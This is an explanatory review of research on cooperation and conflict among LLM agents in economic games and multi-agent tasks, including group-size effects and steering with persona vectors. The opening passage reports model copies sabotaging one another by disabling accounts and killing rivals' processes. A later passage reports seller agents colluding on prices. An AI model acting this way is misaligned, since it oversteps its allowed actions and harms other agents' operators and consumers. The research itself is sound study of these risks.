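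Another experiment gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts or writing scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's processes. Over 120 trials per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 per cent of the time. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or did not end at all.

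Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had the two highest cooperation rates of all the models in Affonso's study, but that was not enough to make them work well together. Their response to defection may predict their behaviour better than their overall cooperation rate does. Opus 4.6 rarely forgave a defection in the games, and a player like that would tend to escalate if it mistook another agent's work for an attack. This explanation is speculative, because the newer Claude models have not played Affonso's games and some of the failures with shared code probably came from a lack of skill.

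Cooperation between agents can also harm everyone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round three. Without one, they still used public listings to match prices to the penny. Competing sellers face much the same dilemma as the players in these games, since each gains by undercutting the others but all lose if everyone does it. A version that is better at sustaining mutual cooperation might therefore work better with other agents but also collude more with competitors, and both behaviours would raise its cooperation rate.

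### Predicting a model's choices from a few examples

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. Za, Panos and Čuhel argue that current behavioural tests give limited guidance about risks in deployment, and propose observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others.

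The forecasts explained 51 per cent of the variance on average and 70 per cent at best. Explaining half the variance reduces the typical error by only about 30 per cent. For example, if a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 35 points, someone who always guessed the average would typically be off by 35 points, and someone using the forecast by about 24. That is an improvement for so few scenarios, but all the decisions come from games, so the result does not show that a game can predict behaviour in a workplace.

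Za and colleagues also examined why models seem to treat copies of themselves better than strangers. They found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy if it expected the stranger's choices to match its own. The better treatment of copies therefore came from expecting matching choices rather than from self-recognition, which fits the earlier finding that several models cooperate more when the prompt describes an opponent as similar. This limits what self-play can predict. Two copies of a model may cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does, and that reason could disappear when the model deals with another company's agent.

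Za and colleagues found that identical instructions about being rational pushed different model families in opposite directions. A prompt that makes a company's current agent more cooperative could therefore make its replacement less cooperative.

### How small differences grow in groups

Even an accurate measure of one model's behaviour may be a poor guide to how a large group behaves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this with three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Twelve copies of a model played a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In every round, half of the copies could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice the amount. The roles then switched.

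No agent met the same partner twice, so agents could not repay gifts directly and cooperation had to depend on reputation. A donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them. The experiment ran for ten generations.

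In this game, small differences in generosity produce large differences in wealth, because every gift increases the total available for later gifts. If everyone gives 44 per cent of their units in every round, the average player finishes a generation with about 238 units, compared with about 554 if everyone gives 54 per cent.

Selection between generations can then widen the gap. Cooperation took hold in the three Claude runs where the first generation gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, but failed in the other two, where it gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of early generosity below which a group falls into mutual defection. Five runs are too few to locate it, but they show that the same version can produce very different groups, so comparing a single run of an old version with a single run of a new one would be nearly worthless.

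In the best run for each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o, according to the Vallinder and Hughes conference summary. Claude's agents wrote increasingly elaborate rules that rewarded generous partners and gave less to stingy ones. When donors could pay to punish recipients, Claude's groups became richer still, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

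Every group consisted of copies of one model, and the agents played only one kind of game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to newer models and much larger groups. As in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiments, the models write their strategies in advance. Each strategy follows a broad instruction either to pursue the collective good or to be selfish. The current version of the paper's test suite covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

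In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated at a rate of 39 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Claude's and 67 per cent for GPT's. A researcher who looked only at these strategies would have ranked Gemini last. But the performance of Gemini's groups declined least as the share of selfish strategies grew, because its selfish strategies cooperated more readily in all but the last round. In a game about a shared resource, Gemini did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of strategies, but in groups of 64 it reached only half the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective.

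Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy one another. Each user chose a model and an instruction, and tended to switch to those of users who earned more. The next table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of imitation, with welfare as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Game | Users choosing "collective", groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
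| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the payoffs explain much of the difference between small and large groups. A player who contributes a point gets back 2/n of it, where n is the size of the group, and so loses half a point in a group of four but 0.97 points in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and other users then copy these cooperators because they do well. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and communication between agents, so Willis and colleagues treat the results as signs of risk, not forecasts.

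In the abstract of the study's first version, from February 2026, Willis and colleagues state that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes for society when agents put individual gain first. They based this on six models from six developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The six models differ in size, developer and reasoning as well as age, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a new generation. The current version has only one model from each of three developers, so it can't isolate that effect either.

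That first version contains a good example of how individually sensible plans can fail when combined. In the collective-risk game, half the group had to contribute in each round to avoid a disaster. Some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies assumed that players would take turns, with even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the players had no way to agree on this. When the others did not follow this pattern, these strategies stopped contributing as a punishment. Groups of 16 or more did very badly.

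A group of agents can reverse its members' individual preferences. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents earned points by choosing the same word from two options. Llama 3.1 preferred one word when it chose alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Beyond a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The agents had no conflict of interest, so the experiment did not test selfishness, but it still gives a reason not to predict a group's cooperation by multiplying one agent's cooperation rate by the number of agents.

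### Looking for a disposition inside the model

A stable disposition to be generous should affect a model's choices in many situations, and it might be detectable in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) looked for such a disposition in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They had it answer 50 moral dilemmas, with some prompts encouraging altruism and others self-interest. They then averaged the activations at one layer of the network for each kind of answer and subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one. The difference, which they call a persona vector, is a direction in the space of possible activations.

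Sun and Zhang used the vector as a measure by calculating how far the model's activations pointed along it while the model played six games, including a dictator game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both this measure and the altruism ratings that GPT-4.1 mini gave the answers. Prompts that encouraged self-interest gave much the same results as no encouragement. The model may be selfish by default, or the vector may capture generosity but not selfishness.

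The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations. In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 out of $100 to $55. Offers also rose in two other games about dividing money. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour. Subtracting the vector to make the model less generous worked poorly, and subtracting large multiples made it more generous in two of the games.

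A vector for forgiveness was less successful. As Sun and Zhang increased it, the model's answers sounded more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30. A developer who judged the vector only by the model's words would have thought that it worked. Researchers found a similar mismatch between words and actions when they compared trust questionnaires with investments.

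Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expected from other players. These changed its predictions more than the vectors for its own behaviour did, so its expectations and its own behaviour are at least partly separate inside the model. This is another reason to measure generosity and expectations separately when comparing versions in a trust game.

The altruism results give some support to reading game scores as dispositions, because one direction influenced choices in several different games. But they cover only generosity in one small model, mostly in one-off games, and the forgiveness results count against that reading. The experiment also shows that researchers can push a model along a direction, but not that two unmodified versions play differently because they start at different points along it. To test that, researchers could find the direction separately in two versions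 of an open model, measure each version's position along it without steering, and check whether the difference predicts how the versions behave in new games and in shared work.
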